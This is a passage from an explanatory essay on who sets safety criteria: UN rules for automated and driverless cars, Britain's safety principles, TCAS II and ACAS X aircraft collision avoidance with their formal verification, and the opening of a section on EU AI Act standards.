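Four smaller amendments followed. In March 2023 the Forum clarified which lane-change events the car must record, and in November 2023 it tidied a cross-reference to another regulation. The third amendment, in November 2024, concerned electromagnetic interference. The fourth, in June 2025, reworded the provisions on restarting the engine and restricted lane changes on some roads. The votes GlobalAutoRegs reports were unanimous, at 39 to 0 twice and then 37 to 0, with about twenty of the countries that apply the regulation absent each time.

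According to the archive's summaries, none of these four amendments changes the driver models. The committee knew from the JRC's work in 2021 that model 1 left out anticipation, so it added a second model but kept the first. The near-crash study appeared in 2024, and model 1 was still in place after the June 2025 changes. A cautious delegate could defend keeping it, since one study of 38 events is thin evidence for rewriting an international regulation. Attention has also moved to the UN's 2026 rules on driverless vehicles, which rely mainly on the manufacturer's own safety case.

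The regulation does well on public access. Its full text is free online, and the JRC has published working code for model 2, so any researcher can run a legal benchmark on a laptop. Olleja and colleagues built their replay with open-source versions of both models. Outsiders found the flaws in model 1 because they could obtain it, but no procedure obliges the committee to respond to their findings.

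A corrected number would also take time to replace the old one, because the transitional provisions let countries continue to grant approvals under any earlier series of the regulation. Even if the committee replaced model 1, a manufacturer might still obtain approval under a text that contains it.

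## Driverless vehicles: the manufacturer writes the safety case and an authority approves it

Regulation 157 covers one task on one kind of road, so a committee could specify following distances and braking rates in its text. A driverless taxi also has to handle junctions, cyclists, roadworks and police officers signalling it to pull over. On 24 June 2026 the same UN forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles that let manufacturers set most of the numbers.

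The rules are two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26. Both cover any automated driving system that performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that the manufacturer declares for it. In March 2026 Japan's delegate, a co-chair of the drafting group, told the forum that the drafts rely more on the company's safety management, its safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* reproduces the minutes.

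Safety cases have a longer history in other industries. Britain has required them for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

### Which countries the rules bind

Regulation 185, like Regulation 157, falls under a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea, so the same mutual recognition of approvals applies. After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) gave notice on 30 July that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. It should take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or have said they won't apply it from that date.

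The GTR falls under a 1998 treaty whose parties also include the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm briefing, describes the GTR as a non-binding template. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, says each party should next start a national procedure for adopting some or all of the text, and a party that finds it cannot do so explains why in writing.

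NHTSA took public comments on the draft for 30 days from 23 January 2026. In July it opened a year-long docket on topics for voluntary guidance, so a binding American version doesn't look close. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's delegate, by contrast, has described a national regulation based on the GTR draft but with additional and more detailed provisions, so China may write into law some of what the UN texts leave to the manufacturer.

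### What the manufacturer writes and what the authority checks

Under Regulation 185, the main steps are these:

1. The manufacturer describes its safety management system, including who makes decisions about safety and how the company finds and treats hazards. The authority audits it. It has to verify, for example, that the company's safety policy covers the risks of the technology, the organisation's structure and evidence of commitment to safety.
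2. The manufacturer documents its simulators, track tests and road tests. The authority evaluates whether they are good enough to support the conclusions.
3. The manufacturer writes the safety case. The main claim is that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk, and narrower claims support it, each with an argument and evidence. The authority reviews the whole structure.
4. The authority carries out confirmatory tests of its own.
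5. After approval, the manufacturer monitors the vehicles in use and reports significant safety events to the authority.

The European Commission proposed guidance for the confirmatory tests in April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, assessors may choose scenarios from the manufacturer's system description and safety claims, and may run them in simulation. The authority may therefore overlook a hazard that the manufacturer overlooked. The main safeguard is that regulators also audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis for gaps.

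In September 2026 the UK told the drafting group that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no corresponding assessment provision and some assessment provisions had no corresponding requirement. It asked whether to align the assessment section with the rest of the regulation, simplify it or remove it.

### Who decides which risks are unreasonable

Both texts require freedom from unreasonable risk and a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. The first requirement does not help much on its own. As *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) explains, the car industry defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so the meaning of "safe" still depends on what counts as "unreasonable".

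Regulation 157 illustrates the second phrase with two driver models. For the new rules, the UK proposed in May 2026 that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). A manufacturer could compare the system with a reference driver, or list the behaviours of a good driver and check the system for each. A July version of the wording, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, adds that no single approach is presumed better and that manufacturers may combine several.

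A manufacturer that wants a numerical safety criterion can use ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle has broken. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the procedure. The manufacturer chooses a rationale for accepting risk, derives an acceptance criterion from it, and then turns the criterion into test targets with clear pass marks.

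The choice of rationale for the risk limit can matter more than any later step. One option is to base the limit on crash statistics from the country of sale. Another is to borrow the criterion of a comparable system already in use. If that system had to be five times safer than human drivers, the borrowed limit is five times stricter than one that only matches the human crash rate. A third option is to ask whether further risk reduction is feasible, which makes the limit depend partly on cost and engineering.

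### A cut-in claim, from criterion to approval

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its car handles motorway cut-ins at least as safely as a competent and careful driver. The numbers in this example are invented.

The manufacturer starts with a reference driver who reacts after ρ seconds and then brakes at a constant b m/s². By the same braking physics as in Regulation 157's cut-in rule, with v_rel as the closing speed, the shortest gap at which this driver avoids a crash is

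g = v_rel × ρ + v_rel² / (2b).

With a closing speed of 10 m/s and braking at b = 6 m/s², a driver with a reaction time ρ of 0.75 s needs a gap of 15.8 m, and a driver with a reaction time of 1.25 s needs 20.8 m. An automated car that needs 18 m therefore fails if it is compared with the first driver and passes if it is compared with the second. The manufacturer chooses ρ and defends the choice with data on human drivers.

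It also wants to show that such crashes will be rare. Say human drivers have one injury crash from a cut-in every 50 million km, and the manufacturer aims for half that rate, one in 100 million km. To support this by road driving alone, with 95% confidence, the car would have to cover about 300 million km without such a crash. This is impractical before approval, so the manufacturer breaks the claim into parts:

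- Its road data suggest one difficult cut-in every 1,000 km, or 100,000 in 100 million km.
- The car may therefore crash in at most one difficult cut-in out of 100,000.
- About 300,000 simulated cut-ins without a crash would support that figure, again with 95% confidence.

The last step holds only if the simulated cut-ins resemble real ones. The simulator and its mix of scenarios are the world model, and the manufacturer writes both. If difficult cut-ins actually occur every 500 km, the permitted crash probability halves and the manufacturer needs 600,000 crash-free runs. If the simulator rarely generates vehicles that cut in and then brake, even many runs will reveal little about how the car handles them.

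The authority now examines the argument. Under the Commission's proposed guidance, it can judge test coverage by operating environment, driving skills, types of scenario and traffic rules, but no single one of these is enough. It might also order 20 cut-ins on a track. If the car passes all 20, the authority can be 95% confident only that the crash probability is below about 14%, so the track tests can't confirm that the car meets the criterion of one in 100,000. They can show whether the real car brakes as the simulated one does.

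The decision therefore depends largely on how the assessor judges the file. The assessor must decide whether 0.75 s is a fair reaction time for a careful driver, whether the road data are representative and whether the simulator is reliable. Under the draft GTR, an assessor with doubts may require demonstrations, audits or more testing, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). If the authority approves, 0.75 s becomes the standard for that vehicle type, but a competitor could still win approval with 1.25 s.

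After approval, 10,000 of these cars driving 30,000 km a year each would cover 300 million km in the first year. The manufacturer couldn't drive that far beforehand, so the claim is first tested directly on its customers and the people around them. A fleet exactly at the limit would have about three injury crashes from cut-ins that year, too few to distinguish it reliably from a somewhat worse fleet.

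### Why the drafters left the criteria open

The drafting group's new terms of reference, as recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, require its proposals to be performance-based and technology-neutral. Some automated cars divide the driving task between separate components, while "end-to-end" systems use a single AI model for everything from perception to decisions. A detailed test of a car's object detector might make no sense for a system without a separate detector.

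Fixed rules also take a lot of work to check. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) uses Regulation 157's rule on following distance as an example of a specific requirement. The rule gives a clear pass or fail in each test, but somebody must check it in a great many scenarios. For open-ended requirements, which have no strict metrics, the manufacturer has to make a convincing argument backed by quantified evidence.

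Politics also favoured flexibility, because a shared list of pass marks would probably have been harder to agree on. OICA, the carmakers' association, praised the outcome for bridging the two treaties and their different certification systems.

Speed is perhaps the best reason to let manufacturers write the safety case. The drafting group's second phase does not have to deliver amendments until January 2029, whereas a manufacturer can revise its safety case whenever its software changes. In October 2026 the Netherlands went further and proposed regulating AI in vehicles through a company's management processes, partly to avoid a new approval for each model update. That would let both corrections and mistakes reach the road quickly.

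These reasons are more convincing for the whole system than for a single parameter. The committee could have set a minimum standard for the reference driver's reactions and left everything else open. But a fixed minimum could stay in force after researchers found it flawed, as Regulation 157's first driver model has.

### Objections and replies

Authorities are already interpreting the rules' central phrase differently, although the forum's publicity presents the rules as a way to prevent "fragmented national approaches" (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Two British agencies have built a test of automated driving from the framework that driving examiners use. For automated lane keeping, the Dutch authority is considering a different benchmark, a driver skilled enough to enter training as an examiner. The two benchmarks may give the same result for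 most cars, but nobody has shown that they do.

Such differences matter more because countries recognise each other's approvals. In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements for authorities also apply to those that receive approvals from abroad. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK's delegate answered that they apply only to the authority granting the approval. A manufacturer therefore has a reason to apply to the authority that asks the easiest questions, because other countries would normally have to accept its approval.

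The drafters' main reply is a guidance document for manufacturers and authorities. It explains the requirements and gives examples of suitable evidence, but creates no new obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), the working party sent it to the forum for discussion in November 2026 and possible adoption in March 2027. If both timetables hold, the regulation will take effect about two months before the guidance is final. Some countries had wanted the guidance earlier, while others feared that changing the timetable would disrupt national consultations.

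A separate workshop on implementation, chaired by Canada, France and Japan, lets authorities compare how they apply the rules. It first met in October 2026. Its two secretaries come from OICA, which represents the manufacturers that seek approvals, and the TÜV Association, which represents German companies that inspect vehicles. Because these industries help run the workshop, authorities might come to apply the rules consistently but leniently.

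Confidentiality is a harder problem. Anyone can read the regulation, but the reaction time, scenario mix and simulator are in a file that the manufacturer shares with the authority and has commercial reasons to keep secret. Outsiders could run Regulation 157's driver models, but they could not rerun 300,000 cut-ins in a proprietary simulator. Information may not flow freely even within the industry. A UK paper on approving driving systems separately from vehicles lists the withholding of information among the possible difficulties.

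The last objection is that developers choose the measure by which an authority will judge them. Defenders can point to the authority's review and to the monitoring duties, since real crashes would still show up even if the manufacturer chose a reaction time that made its vehicle look safe. The regulations also set reporting thresholds, partly based on what triggers a vehicle's event data recorder, so the manufacturer has less control over which crashes it reports than over the criterion in its safety case.

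Monitoring could also give warnings before many people are hurt. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, the Commission has tested possible indicators on SHRP2, the American driving study used in the near-crash research on Regulation 157. The data contained 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Time to collision separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.832. Following distance had an AUC of 0.883, which means it indicated a higher risk for a randomly chosen crash than for a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. These results are encouraging for monitoring a whole fleet, but the drivers were human, and automated cars may crash in ways that following distance does not predict.

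Somebody still has to decide when bad results amount to unreasonable risk. SAE International, an engineering standards body, proposed that a performance problem should count only if analysis of its frequency and severity shows an unreasonable risk within the declared operating conditions. Under this rule, one odd event rightly isn't enough to condemn a fleet. But the proposal doesn't say how frequent or severe a problem must be, so the dispute over the threshold resumes after approval.

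These rules have been drafted somewhat more openly than Regulation 157 was. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, has co-signed many of the recent proposals on handing control back to a human driver. In May 2026 Sentient Futures, an animal-welfare organisation, asked the working party to include animals in the definition of "other road user". The experts replied that the draft already listed animal behaviours, asked whether cars would have to respond to insects, and postponed the matter. The drafting group is due to discuss assessments of the "competent and careful driver" in The Hague from 7 to 11 December, so the benchmark is not yet settled.

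### The British minister's safety principles

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a self-driving vehicle needs both type approval and authorisation from the Secretary of State for Transport before it can go on the road. The minister must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The minister writes that statement, but the Act sets its two aims. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and they must make British roads safer than they would otherwise be.

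The UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains the draft of ten principles published on 17 June. The one closest to the cut-in example is for vehicles to "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively". No machine could check compliance with that wording, and a developer would still have to supply the reaction time.

Two other principles would restrict the developer's choices more. Comparisons with human drivers should use data that sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. So a manufacturer could hardly justify a reaction time of 1.25 s with data that included drivers looking at their phones. Vehicles should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users, so a manufacturer could not justify a large rise in deaths among cyclists by pointing to a fall in total deaths.

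The public had more chances to take part than at the UN. The government called for evidence in the summer of 2025 and commissioned six workshops in three places. It then invited anyone to comment on the draft, noting that respondents needed no technical expertise. That consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The government expects the full legal framework by late 2027, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026). The minister must publish a yearly assessment of how the vehicles perform, which would give outsiders at least some of the evidence they cannot get from a confidential safety case.

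Some participants suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government declined, arguing that small trials would not produce enough data, that collision records are unreliable in some areas, and that crash statistics arrive too late for a decision on authorisation. These are good reasons not to make a crash rate the test for authorisation, but they are less persuasive against publishing a target for the annual review, by which time more data will be available. The government also worries about where to set the benchmark.

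Others wanted a higher standard than "careful and competent", which they thought was too low for machines that don't get tired. The government cites research by Waymo, the American robotaxi company, that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million driverless miles. It still kept the lower standard, partly because nobody had defined a higher one and partly because it feared that a stricter British rule would add to the international requirements and delay deployment. The UN draft had therefore already narrowed the minister's practical options before the British public saw the principles.

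## Aircraft collision avoidance: a standards body writes the algorithm

Aviation regulators require all manufacturers of collision avoidance equipment for airliners to follow the same decision logic, whereas the new rules for driverless vehicles leave most of the numbers to the manufacturer. A private committee sets out the aviation logic in a document of more than a thousand pages.

TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System) works independently of air traffic control and uses replies from the transponders of nearby aircraft to estimate where they are heading. When another aircraft comes too close, TCAS II first gives a traffic advisory, which is only a warning. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction to the pilot such as "climb". The logic selects the direction that would leave the larger vertical gap, then the gentlest manoeuvre that still leaves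 a safe gap. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the two units coordinate so that one pilot climbs and the other descends.

The committee belongs to RTCA, a private US standards body for aviation equipment. It works jointly with a group from RTCA's European counterpart, EUROCAE.

### From the committee's text to a legal duty

In *Collision Avoidance Systems* (2023), Maggard of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets out the documents that connect the committee to the airline:

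1. RTCA and EUROCAE agree on minimum operational performance standards, which contain the logic. Each body publishes them under its own number, so TCAS II version 7.1 is both DO-185B and ED-143.
2. The FAA issues a Technical Standard Order, which tells manufacturers what a type of equipment must meet. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues a European equivalent.
3. An operating rule obliges airlines to carry equipment that meets the order.

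The American operating rule requires large turbine-powered airliners to have TCAS II version 7.0 "or a later version". Airlines may therefore install a newer version without a change in the rule, but they don't have to. They may also keep the older version 6.04A Enhanced in an aeroplane that had it before May 2003, for as long as they can repair the unit.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1332/2011* (2011) originally named only version 7.1. The committee published the standard for a newer system, ACAS X, in October 2018, but airlines could not use that system instead until the Commission's amendment to the regulation took effect in March 2025. Static incorporation thus kept an approved alternative out of European airliners for more than six years.

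Regulators had a larger role in the ACAS X standard than the names on its cover suggest. According to minutes of a November 2022 meeting (RTCA, 2023), EASA had asked for a quick revision so that its planned rule could refer to a "clean" text. The speaker who reported this request then praised the "Program Office Team", apparently the FAA's, for producing the draft so fast. If so, one regulator requested the revision and another drafted it before the private committee approved it.

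The standards bodies then sell the standards. EUROCAE's *MOPS for ACAS Xa with ACAS Xo Functionality* (2023), the revised ACAS X standard, costs €1,000 for non-members and is free for full members. The second of its two volumes contains the algorithms. RTCA charges $1,555 for an electronic copy of a comparable standard, on the equipment that aircraft use to broadcast their position.

The EU regulation is free to read, but it doesn't contain the collision avoidance logic or name the document that does. It refers to "version 7.1", which means RTCA's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System II* (2008), a 1,293-page document that readers must buy. The price hardly matters to an avionics company, but it may well deter a student or campaigner who suspects a mistake. Litigants in the United States have fought over paid-for standards that the law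 relies on.

### A formal specification that pilots could review

The first TCAS II standard, adopted in 1983, mixed English with pseudocode, which resembles a computer program but is meant for people to read. The pseudocode alone took up about 300 pages, and by 1992 the standard had gone through six extensive revisions. In 1990 a committee from industry and government began to write a clearer specification in English. Meanwhile, Nancy Leveson's group at the University of California, Irvine, was writing a formal specification as a research experiment. The committee abandoned its own draft and adopted the group's formal specification as the official one.

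*Requirements Specification for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, Heimdahl and colleagues, 1992) describes TCAS II as a state machine, which lists the conditions the system can be in and the rules for moving between them. For example, another aircraft can be a threat, a potential threat, nearby traffic or other traffic. Leveson and colleagues estimated that the full machine has at least 10⁴⁰ states, but they grouped these so that the diagram needed only about 100 and fitted on five pages.

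The rules were harder to present. The researchers first wrote them in predicate calculus, the notation of formal logic. The reviewers, who included pilots, airline representatives and engineers from equipment makers, told them to use something else. Replacing parts of the formulas with English phrases helped little. While looking for a better notation, the researchers found logical errors in their original formulas that they had missed.

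They settled on tables of true and false entries. The table below uses that form for one of their rules, which determines whether another aircraft is a potential threat. It is based on their English description of the rule.

| Condition | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft passes the range test | T | T |
| It reports its altitude | T | F |
| It is airborne | T | · |
| It passes the altitude test | T | · |
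| Own aircraft is below 15,500 ft | · | T |

A case applies if every entry in its column matches, and a dot means the condition doesn't matter. The aircraft is a potential threat if either case applies. The English description requires an airborne aircraft that reports its altitude to pass the altitude test, but leaves unclear how to treat an aircraft that reports its altitude from the ground. Whoever fills in the table has to decide, and here such an aircraft fits neither column, so it is not a potential threat. Leveson and colleagues found that their reviewers noticed omissions once they had to consider each dot.

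After a tutorial of about ten minutes, aviation experts with little or no knowledge of software found errors in the specification. The layout also helped. Every name came with the page number of its definition, and an English explanation appeared below each table. Constants were written as labeled numbers, so readers saw "300 ft" where it applied instead of having to look it up in an appendix. The researchers had at first hidden as much detail as possible at each level of the diagram, as programmers often do, but they largely stopped because it made the rules harder to follow.

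This is good evidence that the people affected by a formal specification can review it, at least if they are professionals. Leveson and colleagues thank FAA staff, engineers from Honeywell, Bendix and Rockwell Collins, and a United Airlines captain, among others, but no passenger representatives.

The researchers could not recover the reasons for many of the rules. Nobody had kept a systematic record of decisions in 15 years of development, and the people responsible were trying to reconstruct them from old memos. The researchers also had to copy some errors and poor decisions from the pseudocode so that their specification would match the units already in service, which regulators had certified against the pseudocode. The state charts did not fully replace the pseudocode. According to its RTCA catalogue entry, a 2013 change to DO-185B amended the two separately, so the committee had to keep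 two versions of the logic consistent.

### Fifteen years to correct a flaw

A resolution advisory can become wrong after TCAS II has given it. If the system tells one pilot to descend and the other to climb, but the second pilot also descends, it should reverse its advice and tell the first pilot to climb. Eurocontrol's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a pilot briefing from the European air traffic organisation, explains that version 7.0 did not reverse an advisory while two converging aircraft stayed within 100 ft of each other's altitude. Two aircraft descending side by side can stay that close until they collide.

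Engineers knew of the flaw by 2000. Eurocontrol's *SIR Final Report* (2004) records that a research project developed a correction, CP112, that year. In 2001 two Japan Airlines jets with 677 people on board came within metres of colliding near Yaizu, Japan. In July 2002 a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 collided over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS II had told the Tupolev's crew to climb, but they descended, as did the Boeing. Eurocontrol lists the flaw as a contributory factor in both.

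| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Researchers develop correction CP112 |
| 2001 | Yaizu near-collision |
| July 2002 | Überlingen collision |
| 19 June 2008 | RTCA publishes the corrected logic as DO-185B |
| September 2008 | EUROCAE publishes it as ED-143 |
| 16 December 2011 | European Commission adopts the rule requiring version 7.1 |
| 1 March 2012 | Duty begins for newly certified aircraft |
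| 1 December 2015 | Duty begins for aircraft certified before March 2012 |

The publication dates come from RTCA's catalogue entry and AeroSafety World (2009), and the last three dates come from the regulation. About eight years passed between the first correction and the revised standard. The Commission adopted its rule three and a half years later, and all the aircraft it covers had to comply four years after that. The flaw affected real flights during this period. FlightGlobal reports that researchers counted eight other European occurrences of the same kind within five years.

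The committee stage took longer than the refitting, and it is difficult to see why two standards bodies needed six years after a fatal collision to publish a correction that already existed in draft. Some of the delay is easy to defend. Airlines can't refit thousands of aircraft overnight, and the European Commission gave the availability of new equipment as its reason for the longer deadline. Old and new units must also coordinate in the air, so a hasty change could introduce a new conflict between them. The revision also dealt with a second problem: pilots often responded to the advisory "adjust vertical speed" by manoeuvring in the wrong direction.

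The American operating rule sets no deadline for version 7.1. In 2023 it still allowed version 7.0, fifteen years after RTCA published the correction.

This case shows a limit of requiring proofs of compliance, because the flaw was in the specification. A manufacturer could have proved that its unit followed version 7.0 perfectly, and the unit would still have failed to reverse its advice. Units need a common specification so that they behave the same way and can coordinate, but any mistake in it goes into every aircraft.

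### ACAS X: choosing weights instead of rules

The FAA began ACAS X to replace TCAS II. The airliner version, ACAS Xa, gives pilots much the same kinds of advice but is designed differently. Engineers supply a statistical model of how aircraft and pilots behave and a penalty for each kind of bad outcome. A computer then calculates which advice has the lowest expected penalty in each situation and stores the results in a large table, which the onboard unit uses in flight.

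In the usual notation, the expected cost of giving advice a in situation s is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′).

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the last term is the cost of the best advice available then. The computer works backwards from the moment when the aircraft pass each other.

The costs determine how readily the system interrupts the pilot. The following numbers are invented. Let an alert cost 1 and a near-collision cost C. In a certain type of encounter, the probability of a near-collision is 0.5% if the system stays silent and 0.1% if it gives an alert. Staying silent then costs 0.005 × C, and an alert costs 1 + 0.001 × C. The alert is cheaper only if C is more than 250. Over 100,000 such encounters, the choice looks like this:

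| Cost of a near-collision | Best advice | Alerts | Near-collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 100 | Stay silent | 0 | 500 |
| C = 1,000 | Alert | 100,000 | 100 |

With C = 1,000, the system prevents 400 near-collisions, but 99,500 of its alerts go to pilots who would have been safe without one. These unnecessary alerts could be dangerous if pilots learn to ignore the system.

The system can also delay an alert. Suppose the other aircraft has a 90% chance of levelling off in the next few seconds, which would end the danger. If it doesn't, a late alert leaves a 1.5% risk of a near-collision. With C = 1,000, the expected penalty is 2 for an immediate alert and 0.1 × (1 + 15) = 1.6 for waiting, so the system waits. Over the 100,000 encounters, waiting avoids 90,000 alerts but results in 50 more near-collisions. If a late alert left a 2% risk instead, the expected penalty for waiting would be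 2.1, and the system would alert immediately.

TCAS II makes the same trade through many separate thresholds. A higher "sensitivity level", for instance, gives more protection but causes more unnecessary alerts. A ratio such as 1,000 to 1 would be easier for a parliament or the public to debate than a collection of thresholds. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports that the actual table gives a near-collision a large negative value and an alert a small negative one.

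The weights probably came from the FAA-led team that developed and tuned the table, since the standards bodies published the system only after years of that work. The team had a reason to keep alerts rare, because it wanted pilots to accept the advice as well as survive the encounter. Passengers might have chosen a different ratio, but they would also have needed to know how pilots respond to frequent alerts.

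ACAS X is harder to review than TCAS II was. A pilot could check one of Leveson's tables after ten minutes of instruction, but the ACAS X table has entries for about 648.6 billion combinations of position, speed and previous advice. People can still read and debate the costs and the model of aircraft behaviour, but only a computer can check what follows from them.

### What the formal verification proved

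*Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) describes such a check. The researchers had FAA funding and worked closely with the development team. They first needed a precise property to check. They defined a near mid-air collision as two aircraft being within 500 ft of each other horizontally and 100 ft vertically. They could not require that this never happen, because two aircraft that are already too close will collide whatever the pilot does.

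Their theorem is therefore conditional. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses it, gives it in a compact form:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)*] nocol

L means that the current advice is safe in the current position. The part in square brackets describes a flight. The system either gives new advice that passes the test L or keeps the old advice (skip), the pilot chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft move. The star means that these steps can repeat any number of times. The formula means that if a flight in the model starts with safe advice and all new advice passes the test, it never contains a near-collision.

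The main work was to find a formula for L. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at the same altitude, with a closing speed of 800 ft/s, and one pilot gets the advice to climb at 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. The model assumes a vertical acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 ft/s². The aircraft reaches its climb rate after 3.1 s, and after t seconds it has gained 25t − 39 ft. It is 100 ft higher after 5.55 s. The other aircraft must still be more than 500 ft away by then, so the advice is safe only if the initial distance exceeds

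500 + 800 × 5.55 = 4,940 ft.

That assumes the pilot responds immediately. A pilot who flies level for five seconds before responding needs 8,940 ft. Jeannin and colleagues also proved a version with a delay, in which the pilot may accelerate in the wrong direction at up to a third of g before complying. As with the UN's model drivers, the assumed reaction time changes which situations count as safe.

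The other assumptions are strong. The system knows all positions and speeds exactly, neither aircraft turns, and the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed and has no collision avoidance system of its own. Jeannin and colleagues argue that assuming straight paths is reasonable because most aircraft fly straight most of the time. A later proof in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) allows the other aircraft to act independently, even in ways that increase the risk of collision.

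### Billions of counterexamples

The theorem covers any system that gives only safe advice. The researchers separately tested whether ACAS X is such a system by comparing L with the advice at every point in the table of a development version called run 13. They counted a point as a counterexample if the table's advice failed the test while some other advice would have passed. With a three-second pilot delay, 15.2 billion points, or 2.3%, were counterexamples. With no delay, the share was 2.4%.

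In one of them, the other aircraft is 4,000 ft ahead and 1,200 ft higher. It is descending at 3,000 ft/min while the pilot's aircraft climbs at the same rate, and they close horizontally at 180 ft/s. If both continued, they would be about 1,000 ft apart vertically when they passed 22 seconds later. The table's advice is "do not climb". The pilot levels off about 155 ft higher, and the two aircraft pass with only 67 ft between them vertically, so following the advice causes the near-collision. Jeannin and colleagues traced this mainly to poor estimates of horizontal timing in the table, and the developers began improving them.

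In another case the system gives no advice although the other aircraft is only 150 ft away horizontally and descending from 1,000 ft above. If the pilot climbs for a second before the system responds, even the strongest available advice to descend comes too late.

The 2.3% is not an accident rate, because the points in the table are not weighted by how often they occur. Some are extreme, such as one in which the aircraft climbs at 10,000 ft/min. The remaining 97.7% includes points where no advice would have passed the test, so it isn't a safety rate. The comparison also left out the values the system calculates between the points and the corrections it makes in flight, for example near the ground.

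Many of the counterexamples also resulted from a deliberate design choice. ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later if necessary, whereas the test L checks whether advice would be safe if the pilot followed it forever. In their 2016 paper, Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem, for advice that the system can still correct in time. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations.

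The remaining cases are more worrying. In one, both aircraft are descending, 1,500 ft apart horizontally and 300 ft apart vertically, and the table's advice is to keep descending. No later advice can guarantee separation, although "do not descend" or "climb" would have worked at the start. The researchers turned such cases into test encounters for the developers. The development team had independently found a fault with the same "do not climb" pattern in simulation, but simulation, unlike the proof, can't cover all the points.

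Jeannin and colleagues proved a property that they had chosen themselves while the system was in development. The designers had optimised a weighted sum of collisions and alerts, and a table can be optimal by that measure but still fail L. The researchers discussed three remedies with the team: penalising unsafe advice during the optimisation, adding a separate component that replaces unsafe advice in flight, or adding the test to the existing in-flight corrections. Each would put safety ahead of reducing alerts in the cases that the theorem covers, so choosing between them partly means deciding how to weight collisions and alerts.

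This approach suits a specification that changes often. The theorem doesn't depend on any particular table, so a new version requires only a new comparison, which took about eight days on a computer cluster. Checking a corrected table could therefore take days, whereas the correction to TCAS II took eight years to be published. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022) reports that the original proof of the theorem took hundreds of hours of human work, and presents a method that derives the formula for the safe region automatically.

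### The altitude below which the system gives no instructions

On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. UA.News' *US lawmakers agree to require air traffic data equipment* (2026) reports that the airliner's collision avoidance system worked properly but gave no manoeuvring instructions because of altitude limits in its design.

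The limits exist because an order to descend is dangerous close to the ground and pilots on final approach have little attention to spare. They also mean that protection stops at a point set in the specification itself. ACAS Xa has similar limits. FlightGlobal's *Collision-avoidance* reports that Neal Suchy, the FAA's TCAS programme manager, told investigators that ACAS Xa too would have given only a traffic alert, and that anything more would require lower limits.

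A bill drafted after the crash would press the FAA to plan for widespread use of ACAS X. On 17 November 2026, American lawmakers agreed in principle to require equipment that shows pilots the positions of other aircraft, and the version the Senate passed sets a deadline of 31 December 2031. Investigators calculated that an alert based on this equipment could have warned the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision. As reported, the agreement does not change the altitude limits.

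## The EU AI Act: standards committees write what the law presumes to be enough

Companies don't have to follow the standards that committees write for the EU's AI Act, but a company that does is presumed to comply with the law. Aviation regulators, by contrast, make a private committee's collision avoidance logic compulsory. The AI standards examined here contain no algorithm, and they let the company set the most important numbers.

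The Act, published in July 2024, puts its heaviest product duties on high-risk AI systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, running critical infrastructure and helping the police. Annex I covers AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. An infusion pump that used AI to control doses would probably be covered by Annex I. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties and a code of practice.

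### From a legal duty to a cited standard

The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems are broad. A provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must manage risks until the remaining risk is acceptable and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure for either. EU product law has left such detail to standards bodies since 1985.

The European Commission describes the route from a duty to a usable standard in its public guidance on the Act:

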